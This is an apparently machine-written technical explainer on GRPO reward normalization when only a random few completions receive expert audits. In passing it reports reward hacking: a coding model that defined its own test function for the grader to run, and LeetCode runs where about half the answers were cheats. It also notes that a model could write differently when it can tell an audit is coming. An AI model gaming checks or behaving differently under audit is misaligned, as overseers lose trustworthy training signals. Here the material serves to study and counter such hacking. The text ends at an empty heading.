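# Group-relative advantage normalization and loss averaging when only a few completions are audited

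## How group-based training uses rewards, and what a random audit supplies

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a turning point because it replaced the critic with comparing answers within the group, which saved memory and still gave strong results in mathematics.

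Developers mostly use GRPO on tasks that a program can score, for example by comparing the last line of a maths answer with the known solution or by running submitted code against tests. Many tasks have no such check, and a model can learn to game the checks that exist. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding environment in which a model learned to define its own test function, which the grader then executed. An expert who read the code would catch this, but paying an expert to read every answer written during training would be too expensive. A project might pay for an expert to read one answer in twenty, chosen at random, and must then decide what the training algorithm should do with the other nineteen.

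### The policy gradient

A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible completion $y$ of a prompt $x$, where a completion is one full answer. The model builds the completion token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so this probability is a product of token probabilities. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good the completion is. In most of what follows it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

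Training tries to raise the expected reward, which for a single prompt is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is the sum of $r\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ over all completions. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many completions. The identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns it into an average over completions that the model itself samples:

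$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,s\,], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The vector $s$ is the gradient of the completion's log-probability, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that log-probability fastest. The method is called policy gradient because a model viewed as a rule for choosing actions is called a "policy". To apply the formula, we sample some completions, multiply each one's $s$ by its reward, average the products and move the parameters a small step in the direction of the average.

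For example, suppose a toy model has two possible completions, a right one with probability 0.25 and a wrong one with probability 0.75, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right one. The log-probability gradient $s$ is then 0.75 for the right completion and −0.25 for the wrong one. The average of $r s$ is $0.25 \times 1 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, which equals the rate at which the probability of the right completion grows with the parameter.

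Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves this average where it was. The change is $-b\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, and $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so making some completions more likely makes others less likely by the same total. Shen and colleagues apply this identity to single steps, which lets them drop any reward the model earned before that step. In the toy model, subtracting 0.25 gives the right completion a product of $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$ and the wrong one a product of $(-0.25)\times(-0.25) = 0.0625$. The weighted average is still 0.1875.

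Using the constant reduces the variance of a single sample's product from about 0.105 to 0.047, so the same precision takes fewer than half as many samples. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on the completion it multiplies. A group's average reward nearly meets this requirement, but not exactly, because the average includes each completion's own reward.

### The GRPO update

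GRPO begins by sampling a group of $G$ completions for the same prompt and collecting their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then standardizes the rewards, which means subtracting the group mean $\bar r$ and dividing by the group standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result $A_i$ is the completion's advantage, which multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. In a group of eight with two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, computed with $G-1$ in the denominator of the variance, as Li and colleagues do. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54.

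The last step turns advantages into a loss, the quantity that the optimizer lowers. Every token in a completion carries the same advantage, and the original form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each completion first and over completions afterwards:

$$L = -\sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{G\,|y_i|}\,\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $i$ runs over the group's completions, $t$ runs over the tokens of completion $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of those tokens. The token terms of a completion add up to its full log-probability, so one downhill step on $L$ moves the parameters along the average of $A_i s_i / |y_i|$.

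Two later variants change parts of this. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation or by completion length, so its advantages in the group above are 0.75 and −0.25. DAPO, among other changes, discards groups in which every completion had the same outcome and averages the loss over all tokens together instead of completion by completion.

Working implementations also use clipping, which limits how far repeated updates on one batch can move the token probabilities, and a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Neither matters for the argument about audits. Li and colleagues write that, at the moment of sampling, a batch moves the parameters along the sum of $A_i s_i$ to first order, up to positive weights for each completion. The rewards affect the model only through the advantages $A_i$.

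### Random audits and the weight 1/q

An audit is an expert's check of one completion, and it reveals the true reward $r$. Suppose each completion has a known probability $q$ of receiving one. The training algorithm still needs a number for every completion, audited or not. Inverse-probability weighting supplies one by dividing an audited reward by its audit rate:

$$z = \begin{cases} r/q & \text{if the expert audited the completion,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

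Horvitz and Thompson published this weighting method in 1952 for surveys that sample some units with higher probability than others. At an audit rate of 5%, each audited completion counts as twenty, representing itself and nineteen unaudited completions.

For any given completion the recorded reward $z$ averages to the true one, because

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x,y] = q\cdot\frac{r}{q} + (1-q)\cdot 0 = r.$$

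The policy gradient needs the average of $z s$, and here the only fact required is that $s$ depends on the completion and not on the audit draw. Hold the completion fixed and average over the draw, then average over completions:

$$\mathbb{E}[z\,s] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid x,y]\; s\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] = \nabla_\theta J.$$

So a project that audits one completion in twenty follows, on average, the same gradient as a project that audits all of them.

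In the toy model, only 1.25% of samples are both right and audited. Each of those contributes $20 \times 0.75 = 15$, and the average is 0.1875 as before. What changes is the variance, which rises from about 0.105 to about 2.78, a factor of 26. That sounds ruinous, but it is a count of samples and not of expert hours. To match the precision of full labelling the toy project must generate 26 times as many completions, of which the expert reads 5%, or about 1.3 times as many as under full labelling. Random auditing at this rate costs a great deal of generation and only a little extra expert time. (The comparison leaves out any subtracted constant, which changes the factor.)

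The equality of averages depends on conditions that a real project can easily break.

The audit rate must be known and above zero for every completion the model might write. A uniform error in the rate does little harm. If the planned rate is 5% but the expert audits only 4%, $z$ averages to $0.8r$ and every step is a fifth too short. An uneven error can do more harm. If the expert skips everything longer than ten pages, long completions always get 0, and the average update is the same as if every long completion had failed. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) encounter a related problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when they compute a correction from a fixed set of audited completions. The correction targets the errors in that set and may not point in the direction that reduces errors in general.

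For a given completion, the chance of an audit must also not depend on the verdict. For example, an expert who awards 0, 0.5 or 1 might abandon half of the audits heading for 0.5 because borderline work is tedious to write up. If an abandoned audit counts as no audit, half-good completions record 0.25 on average, which is half the intended value. The audit rate can vary with the completion, as long as each audited reward is divided by the rate that applied to it. The model must also be unable to tell while writing that an audit is coming. Otherwise it could write differently for the expert, and the audited completions would no longer represent the others.

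Finally, $z$ must enter the update linearly. The proof replaces $z$ with its average, which is valid when $z$ is only multiplied by $s$ and summed with other such products, but not when $z$ is squared. For a successful completion, the average of $z^2$ is $q \times (1/q)^2 = 1/q$, which is 20 when $q$ is 5%, while the square of the true reward is 1. Changing the expert's behaviour cannot correct this difference.

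Li and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards with the group mean subtracted. In their setting the audits correct an automatic check, and the weighted corrections give the same expected gradient as auditing every completion that passed it. Because the proof relies on linearity, the expected gradient is the same whether the auditor takes whole groups or scattered completions, provided each completion has the same chance of an audit. The grouping changes only the noise. They warn that dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the result. They also warn that even where the gradient is right on average, the parameter step may not be, because gradient clipping (a cap on the size of the whole gradient) and adaptive optimizers (which rescale each parameter's step according to its recent gradients) are nonlinear. The second warning also applies to the plain estimator $zs$.

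### From random labels to random review

Paul Christiano described the underlying problem in his May 2016 essay "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning". The learner observes its reward in only some episodes, but its performance counts in all of them. In the version with random labels, each episode has a fixed probability of coming with its reward. In another version, the learner chooses when to ask for the reward. Christiano pointed out that an ordinary algorithm can ignore the unlabelled episodes, but it then learns slowly. He thought the interesting challenge was to learn from them too.

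Under inverse-probability weighting, an unaudited completion contributes $0 \times s$ to the estimate, so the method gets the direction right on average but learns nothing from the text of unaudited completions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead trained a model on people's comparisons of pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and used that model to supply the reward everywhere else. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. Unlike the weighted audit, which is only noisy, a learned reward can be wrong in a consistent direction.

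*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses random review by a judge, with explicit weights. Its protocol has two models and an outside judge, who may be a human. One model, the solver, answers or abstains. The other, the auditor, flags answers as wrong. The judge reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged answer with probability $\rho$. The random draw happens after the solver has answered and the auditor has decided whether to flag, and neither model can observe it. Errors can therefore still reach the judge even if the auditor never flags anything.

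The judged answers are now a lopsided sample, heavy with flagged ones, and the estimator corrects for this:

$$\widehat W = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{\text{flagged}} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{\text{unflagged but judged}} g_i\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of submitted answers, and $g_i$ is the value assigned to answer $i$ based on its flag and the judge's verdict. A flagged answer counts once because the judge always reads it, and an unflagged answer that the judge happens to read counts $1/\rho$ times. Suppose the solver submits 1,000 answers, the auditor flags 200 of them, and $\rho$ is 5%. The judge reads the 200 flagged answers and about 40 of the other 800, and each of those 40 counts 20 times.

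Agarwal and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased for value as the judge would measure it, which may differ from true correctness, and that its variance is high when $\rho$ is small. They also insist that an unjudged answer should not go into the training data as verified correct. An expert's audits have the same limitation as the judge's, since $z$ averages to the expert's verdict even when the expert is wrong.

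Their estimator is used in a simpler way than $z$ is in GRPO, though. It produces a single average, the value of the whole arrangement to its owner, which an outer program would use to choose the reward settings for the two models. This average does not pass through a policy gradient, a group comparison or a division by a random quantity. The protocol is also only a proposal so far, because the paper's experiments use programming tasks, where automatic tests determine whether an answer is correct. Li and colleagues and Moya and colleagues are the closer precedents for weights inside the training update, but both use audits to correct an easily computed reward that every completion already has. Without such a reward, the whole training signal has to come from the audits.

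### One audited success among eight

A single small case is enough to follow the audit through the rest of the update. The group has $G = 8$ completions and the audit rate is $q = 5\%$. The expert happens to check one completion and finds a success, so the recorded rewards are

$$z = (20,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0).$$

If each of a group's eight completions has an independent 5% chance of being audited, about 28% of groups contain exactly one audit, and most of the others contain none. When the expert finds a good completion, it is therefore typically the only one audited in its group.

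Some of the seven completions with zero reward may be successes that the expert did not check. Suppose completions 1, 2 and 3 of the eight are successes, and the expert checked only number 1 of these. With full labels, the plain policy-gradient estimate for this group would be $(s_1 + s_2 + s_3)/8$. The audited estimate is $20\,s_1/8 = 2.5\,s_1$, which is poor on this draw because it gives the first completion 20 times its correct weight and omits the other two successes. Over many draws on the same group, each success has a coefficient in the numerator of 20 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1, and each failure always has a coefficient of 0, so the average of the audited estimates equals the full-label estimate.

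They cancel because the numbers have so far only been multiplied by $s$ and added. GRPO also subtracts a mean that includes the 20, divides by a standard deviation that includes it too, and spreads the result over completions of unequal length. DAPO discards some groups based on their rewards. Which of these steps are not linear in $z$?

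## Recording unaudited completions and subtracting the group mean

Subtracting the group mean is linear in $z$ because each recorded reward enters the mean multiplied by the constant $1/G$. No reward is squared and no random quantity appears in a denominator, so the proof for the plain estimator carries over with one small change of scale. But the convention for recording unaudited completions matters, because in a group of eight with a single audit, seven of the rewards in the mean come from that convention rather than from the expert.

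A project can record 0 for an unaudited completion and divide audited rewards by the audit rate, as above. It can also record 0 without dividing the audited rewards, leave unaudited completions out of the group, or fill in a predicted reward. A training program will run with any of these choices, but the updates differ considerably.

### Weighted rewards and the factor (G−1)/G

With weighted rewards and mean-centring, the update from one group is

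$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (z_i - \bar z)\, s_i, \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} z_j.$$

The mean contains completion $i$'s own recorded reward, so it helps to separate that part from the rest:

$$z_i - \bar z = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big) z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \ne i} z_j.$$

Now multiply by $s_i$ and average. The previous section showed that $\mathbb{E}[z_i s_i] = \nabla_\theta J$. For any other completion $j$, the model sampled it independently of $i$ and the audit draw ignored the text of both, so $\mathbb{E}[z_j s_i] = \mathbb{E}[z_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0$. Only the first part survives:

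$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

In a group of eight the average update points in the right direction and is an eighth too short.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) restores the missing eighth by subtracting the average of the *other* completions' rewards. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), which credits the method to Kool and colleagues and to Ahmadian and colleagues, proves it unbiased by the same independence argument. The two versions differ only by a constant:

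$$z_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} z_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(z_i - \bar z).$$

For the recorded rewards $(20, 0, \dots, 0)$, the group mean is 2.5. Mean-centring gives the audited success an advantage of 17.5 and each of the other seven completions −2.5. Leave-one-out gives 20 and about −2.86, each 8/7 times the mean-centred value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, derives the same factor for the advantages of Dr. GRPO.

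Researchers disagree about whether the factor matters. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat it as a constant that the learning rate absorbs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, a study of models that write GPU code over several rounds of revision, call it a bias and remove it. They argue that a rare success raises the group mean and so reduces its own advantage, and that the shrinkage varies when groups differ in size. The first argument matters little when group size is fixed, because leave-one-out multiplies the advantages of the rare success and every failure by the same 8/7. The second is a real concern, because in their setting some answers drop out in later rounds, which leaves smaller groups and shorter steps. Random audits can cause the same problem in a worse form if the project counts only audited completions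 as group members.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, offer another way to look at the mean. They show that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, an average of some function over all pairs (or larger subsets) of observations. For the centred update, the pairs appear explicitly:

$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i}(z_i-\bar z)\,s_i \;=\; \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(z_i - z_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

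Each pair moves the model towards the completion with the higher reward and away from the other, and a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO is asymptotically as good as an oracle algorithm that knows the true value function, which is the expected reward at the model's current ability. They use this result to explain why a group average can replace a trained critic.

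The theorem applies to groups in which a reward model scores every completion. In the group with one audited success, 21 of the 28 pairs contain two unaudited completions and contribute nothing. The other seven combine the audited success with an unaudited completion.

### Recording 0 without the weight

Suppose the project records $r$ for an audited completion instead of $r/q$. A success then receives 0.05 on average and a failure receives 0. Every success is equally likely to be audited, so successes still average more than failures, although within a single group the rule is unfair to good completions that the expert did not read. The expected update is $q$ times the weighted one, so it has the same direction and a twentieth of the length. Multiplying the learning rate by 20 restores the length, and an adaptive optimizer makes most of that adjustment automatically.

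The missing weight matters more when another term in the loss has a fixed size. A KL penalty tuned for ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 becomes twenty times as strong relative to the reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that RLOO subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. In RLOO, the penalty is known for every completion, audited or not, so the project should divide only the expert's reward by $q$ and then subtract the penalty.

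Dividing the reward by the audit rate also matters when that rate varies. If the expert audits 10% of short completions and 2% of long ones, then without the division a successful short completion receives an average reward of 0.10 and a successful long one 0.02, so training favours short answers.

### Leaving unaudited completions out

Omitting unaudited completions avoids assuming anything about them. The group mean becomes the mean of the audited rewards, and only audited completions receive an advantage. But if the group contains only one audit, the mean equals that completion's reward, so its advantage is zero whether it succeeds ($1 - 1 = 0$) or fails ($0 - 0 = 0$), and the expert's audit does not change the model.

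The earlier proof shows more generally that, with $n$ audited completions in the group, the expected update per audited completion is $(1 - 1/n)\,\nabla_\theta J$. Liu and colleagues obtain the same formula for groups that contain $n$ valid answers. The expected update is therefore zero when $n = 1$. Leave-one-out does not help in that case, because there are no other audited completions to average.

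At an audit rate of 5%, most groups of eight are useless under this rule:

| Audits in the group | Share of groups | Update if unaudited completions are left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | None |
| One | 27.9% | None |
| Two or more | 5.7% | Possible, if the audited rewards differ |

An audited completion has no audited sibling with probability $0.95^7$, or about 70%, so the project wastes about that share of the expert's checks by discarding them before training. The remaining groups still give an update that is right on average. Replacing each missing reward with the mean of the audited ones doesn't help, because the group mean stays the same and a lone audit still gets an advantage of zero.

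### Filling in a prediction

Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be a predicted reward, from a trained reward model for example, and suppose the project uses the expert's $r$ where it has one and $\hat r$ everywhere else. The average recorded reward for a completion is

$$q\,r + (1-q)\,\hat r,$$

so at 5% the expected update is one part true gradient to nineteen parts gradient of the predictor's score. Any error common to all completions for a prompt cancels with the mean. Errors that differ between completions do not.

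A predictor might give 0.9 to confident answers and 0.3 to hesitant ones, whether or not they are correct. A confident wrong answer would then average $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ more than a hesitant wrong one, while a correct answer would average only 0.05 more than an equally confident wrong one. Training would put about eleven times as much weight on tone as on correctness.

In LeetCode runs by Li and colleagues, an exploitable test gave 3.5 to every answer it passed and 0.5 to honest failures. A stronger check then examined a random third of the passing answers and reduced the reward of any caught cheat to −2.5, without weighting. In the last ten of 40 training steps, between 46% and 56% of answers were cheats in each of three runs, compared with 53% with no audits. Much of the reason is that a cheat still averaged $0.67 \times 3.5 - 0.33 \times 2.5 \approx 1.5$, well above the reward for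 an honest failure. These runs also divided by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages, but the rewards already favored cheating over failing honestly.

The proof also fails when a completion's predicted reward depends on the rest of its group. Majority voting, a popular substitute for labels, gives a reward of 1 to completions whose final answer matches the group's most common answer. Each completion therefore helps determine its siblings' rewards, so their average is no longer independent of it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that, for such rewards, the true gradient of the group's average reward credits a completion with its own expected reward plus its effect on the others' rewards. RLOO and mean-centring instead *subtract* $1/(G-1)$ of that effect. Weighted audits avoid this problem because the expert judges each completion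 separately.

Using the same prediction for every completion is harmless. If we fill in a constant $b$ for each unaudited completion and then subtract $b$ from every value, audited completions get $r - b$ and the rest get 0.

### The group mean as a source of noise

Under the weighted rule, each of the seven unaudited completions in the running example receives −2.5, even though some of them may be excellent. Because the −2.5 comes from another completion's reward, these downward pushes cancel on average over many groups. Within any single group they don't, so the step makes seven arbitrary completions less likely.

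People usually subtract a mean to reduce noise. To check whether this works here, we can scale the advantages so that the expected update equals the true gradient, then average their squares. This average is proportional to the noise in the update if we assume, as simplifications, that the size of $s$ is unrelated to the reward and that different completions have roughly unrelated gradients.

With full labels and a 50% success rate, raw rewards have an average square of 0.5. Subtracting the leave-one-out mean lowers this to $0.25 \times 8/7$, or about 0.29, which is the benefit GRPO normally gets from its group.

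With weighted audits at 5%, the recorded rewards have an average square of 10 and a variance of 9.75. Subtracting the leave-one-out mean raises the average square to $9.75 \times 8/7 \approx 11.1$, which makes the update noisier. The group mean is supposed to estimate the success rate of 0.5, but it is 0 in the roughly 82% of groups with no audited success and 2.5 in most of the others.

A short calculation gives the break-even point. Let $p$ be the success rate. Without centring the average square is $p/q$. With leave-one-out it is $\frac{G}{G-1}\big(\frac{p}{q} - p^2\big)$. The second is smaller only when

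$$G\,q\,p > 1,$$

that is, when a group contains more than one audited success on average. The running example has 0.2. At this audit rate and success rate, the group would need more than 40 completions before its mean reduced the noise.

### Subtracting a guess before weighting

A project can get the benefit of a baseline (a number subtracted from the reward) by choosing one in advance and subtracting it before dividing by $q$:

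$$z = \begin{cases} (r-b)/q & \text{if the expert audited the completion,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a given completion, this averages to $r - b$. Subtracting the constant $b$ doesn't change the expected gradient, so $b$ introduces no bias even if it is a bad guess.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a success rate of 50% and $b = 0.5$, an audited success is now recorded as +10, an audited failure as −10 and an unaudited completion as 0. The variance of $z$ falls from 9.75 to 5, while with full labels it would be 0.25.

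The difference comes from the order of subtraction and weighting. Subtracting the baseline of 0.5 after weighting reduces the average square only from 10 to 9.75, because 0.5 is small compared with a recorded reward of 20. It also gives every unaudited completion an advantage of −0.5, whereas subtracting the baseline before weighting keeps their advantage at 0.

The change also lets failed audits affect training. Under $z = r/q$, a failed audit is recorded as $0/0.05 = 0$, the same value as an unread completion, so the training algorithm treats a completion the expert rejected like one the expert never saw. At a 50% success rate, half of the expert's verdicts therefore have no effect.

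The guess $b$ helps more when the model succeeds more often. When $b$ equals the true success rate, the average square falls from $p/q$ to $p(1-p)/q$, a reduction by the factor $1-p$. With $q = 0.05$, it falls only from 2 to 1.8 at a 10% success rate, but from 18 to 1.8 at 90%. Without a baseline, a model that usually succeeds receives large positive updates for routine successes and no update from the rare failures it ought to unlearn.

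The guess $b$ can be rough, since any positive value below $2p$ gives less noise than no guess. The project could use the average of earlier audits on similar prompts. A separate average for each prompt would take a long time to settle, because each visit to a prompt yields only 0.4 audits on average. The guess must not depend on the outcome of the audit it is applied to. If $b$ is the average audited reward in the current group, a lone audit has $r - b = 0$, the same result as under the omission rule.

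Subtracting the group mean helps even less once a guess has been subtracted. Applying leave-one-out after subtracting the right guess raises the average square from 5 to about 5.7. For 0/1 rewards, centring adds noise for every value of the guess $b$ if a group contains fewer than one audit on average. So the cleanest choice at a 5% audit rate is to subtract $b$, weight, and turn off the trainer's own centring. If a project cannot turn it off, noise increases by about a seventh, which is tolerable.

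### One audit per group or eight

A batch of 100 prompts with eight completions each contains 800 completions, so a 5% audit rate gives about 40 audits. If the completions to audit are chosen at random, they fall in about 34 groups, usually one to a group. The project could instead choose five groups at random and audit every completion in them. Each completion has a 5% chance of being audited under either plan, so with mean-centring the two plans differ only in their noise.

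The table uses the average squared advantage from above, for a group of eight, a 5% audit rate and a 50% success rate. The last column gives the number of expert checks needed to match the precision of full labelling, divided by the number full labelling would use.

| Rule | Average squared advantage | Expert checks, relative to full labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Every completion audited, group mean subtracted | 0.29 | 1 |
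| Scattered audits, $r/q$ or 0, no mean subtracted | 10 | 1.75 |
| Scattered audits, $r/q$ or 0, group mean subtracted | 11.1 | 1.95 |
| Scattered audits, unaudited completions left out | 31.5 | 5.5 |
| Scattered audits, $(r-0.5)/q$ or 0, no mean subtracted | 5 | 0.88 |
| Random whole groups audited, group mean subtracted | 5.7 | 1 |

Recording 0 for unaudited completions and leaving out the weight $1/q$ gives the same figures as recording $r/q$, given a higher learning rate to make up for the shorter step. Scattered audits with a guess do slightly better than full labelling because the exact success rate is a better baseline than the average reward of the seven other completions in the group. In every audited row, the model still has to write about 17 to 110 times as many completions as under full labelling.

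Auditing whole groups makes the ordinary group mean useful again, because all eight rewards in an audited group are real and come from completions of the same prompt. It also removes the need to guess a success rate, which helps considerably when prompts vary in difficulty. Guessing 0.5 for every prompt gives an average square of 5 whatever the success rate, since $(r - 0.5)^2$ is always 0.25. A whole-group audit gives about 2.1 on prompts where the model succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, though it uses some audits on groups in which all eight verdicts agree.

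Scattering audits reaches more prompts, a benefit that is not reflected in the table. Eight answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so their gradients overlap, and the eighth audit of a group adds less than the first audit of a new one. In the example, whole-group auditing leaves 95 of the 100 prompts with no effect on the step. However, an expert who has worked through a hard problem once can probably judge eight answers to it faster than eight answers to different problems. A project has reason to scatter its audits if it has a decent estimate of each prompt's success rate. Otherwise, it is probably better off auditing whole groups, or at least several answers per group, since even two audits in the same group avoid the omission rule's guaranteed zero.

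### Experiments with scarce labels

Several experiments have trained models with rewards for only some of the data, but they do not directly address groups in which only some completions are audited. In mathematics, a label is normally the correct answer to a *prompt*. Once a project has bought that answer, a program can compare all eight completions with it at no further cost. Each group in these experiments is therefore either fully labelled or fully unlabelled, and the experiments mainly compare ways of handling the unlabelled prompts.

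In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave true labels to 20% of the prompts and predicted the rest with a graph neural network, which links each new prompt to similar labelled prompts and passes information along the links. Averaged over ten benchmarks and six random seeds, the method reached 96.6% of the performance of full labelling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 97.3% with a 3-billion-parameter one. A baseline that discarded the unlabelled prompts scored 62.7 against 70.5 for full labels on the smaller model (89%) and 75.7 against 79.1 on the larger (96%). Discarding four-fifths of the prompts did fairly little harm because every remaining group was complete, whereas discarding unaudited completions *within* a group removes the completions needed for comparison. The paper leaves expert-graded mathematical proofs, a task much closer to expert audits, to future work.

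In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the training program choose which prompts to label. They first tested majority-vote rewards without labels. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed because wrong majorities reinforced themselves. Training stayed stable when they masked the wrong votes. Their method uses one classifier to estimate whether a majority vote is right and another to estimate how much a true label would change the group's advantages. It uses a 20% label budget on the prompts where that change looks largest. For the remaining prompts, it keeps votes that look reliable, but gives them less weight, and drops the rest. The proof for random audits does not cover this method, because it selects prompts deliberately and does not divide the update by a selection probability.

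In *TRAPO* (2025), Yang, Zhu and colleagues supplement a fixed set of labelled prompts with unlabelled ones whose pass rates change over training as those of the labelled prompts do. The unlabelled prompts receive majority-vote rewards. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled prompts, the model averaged 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 38.3% for the best label-free method trained on 45,000 prompts. Simply adding 3,000 prompts with entropy-based rewards to the 1,000 labelled ones gained only 0.6 points. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled prompts, the method beat training on all 45,000 with labels. Labels alone cannot explain that result, so the selection of prompts presumably contributed.

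Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoMin* that this selection used only about 12.3% of the unlabelled prompts that had reliable votes. They filter the votes by comparing the model's internal activations on each answer with its activations on labelled correct and incorrect answers. With a tenth of the labels, they too report better results than full labelling, and a score 4.1 points above the strongest competing method.

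In all four studies, the rewards for every completion in a group come from the same kind of source, so no group has one completion with a real verdict and seven without. No published experiment appears to train on such groups at an audit rate near 5%.

Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment in their second environment, an arithmetic task called Countdown-Code. They sampled eight answers per prompt, audited 28% of the passing answers individually, and weighted the corrections by the inverse of that rate. They subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. Cheating fell below 1% in all three runs, as the unbiased expected update would suggest. But accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than under a design with the same budget that audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first. That design is biased but less noisy. Auditing every passing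 answer gave a final accuracy within about two points of that design's.

A weighted correction applied to randomly chosen whole groups lost about as much, 8.0 to 11.5 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auditing whole groups rather than single answers, because only the whole-group correction used standardized advantages. Still, it suggests that random audits can hurt performance in either arrangement, even when the update is correct on average. These runs were also easier than the running example, because their audit rate was more than five times as high and every unaudited answer kept a reward from the automatic test.

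## Dividing by the standard deviation when every completion is scored

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division is not linear in the recorded rewards, so the proof for random audits no longer applies. Researchers disagree about the division even in the simpler case where an automatic check scores every completion. When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing changes how far the model moves on each prompt but not, on average, the direction, so most of the dispute is about how much weight each prompt should get.

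### The group-standard-deviation identity

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ completions in a group succeed. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big) = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}.$$

(This version divides by $G$. The version with $G-1$ makes $\sigma$ about 7% larger in every group of eight, which only rescales the learning rate.)

After standardization each success has the advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each failure has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Write $\bar s_+$ for the mean log-probability gradient of the successes and $\bar s_-$ for that of the failures. The $k$ successes together add $k(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ times $\bar s_+$ to the sum of the $A_i s_i$, and the $G-k$ failures subtract the same multiple of $\bar s_-$. Averaging over the group divides this multiple by $G$, which leaves $k(G-k)/G^2$ divided by $\sigma$. Since $k(G-k)/G^2$ is the variance $\sigma^2$, the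 multiple is simply $\sigma$, and the group's update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any model and any group size, as long as the group contains at least one success and one failure. It leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by completion length. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng had already used the same formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), and they credit it to earlier work by Deng and colleagues.

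Without the division, the factor in front is the variance $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. Both rules push the model away from the group's failures and towards its successes along the same line, and they differ only in the length of the step. For a group of eight, the factors are:

| Successes | Factor without division ($\sigma^2$) | Factor with division ($\sigma$) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 3.02 |
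| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 2.31 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

In a group with one success, subtracting the mean gives the success an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.331, changes these to 2.65 and −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are ±0.5 before the division and ±1 after it. The factor for the evenly split group is 2.3 times that for the group with one success if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and 1.5 times if it also divides.

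Dividing by the standard deviation makes extreme prompts count for more than they would under mean-centring, but GRPO still takes its longest steps on evenly split groups. The division is sometimes described, incorrectly, as making extreme prompts count the most.

### The difficulty bias

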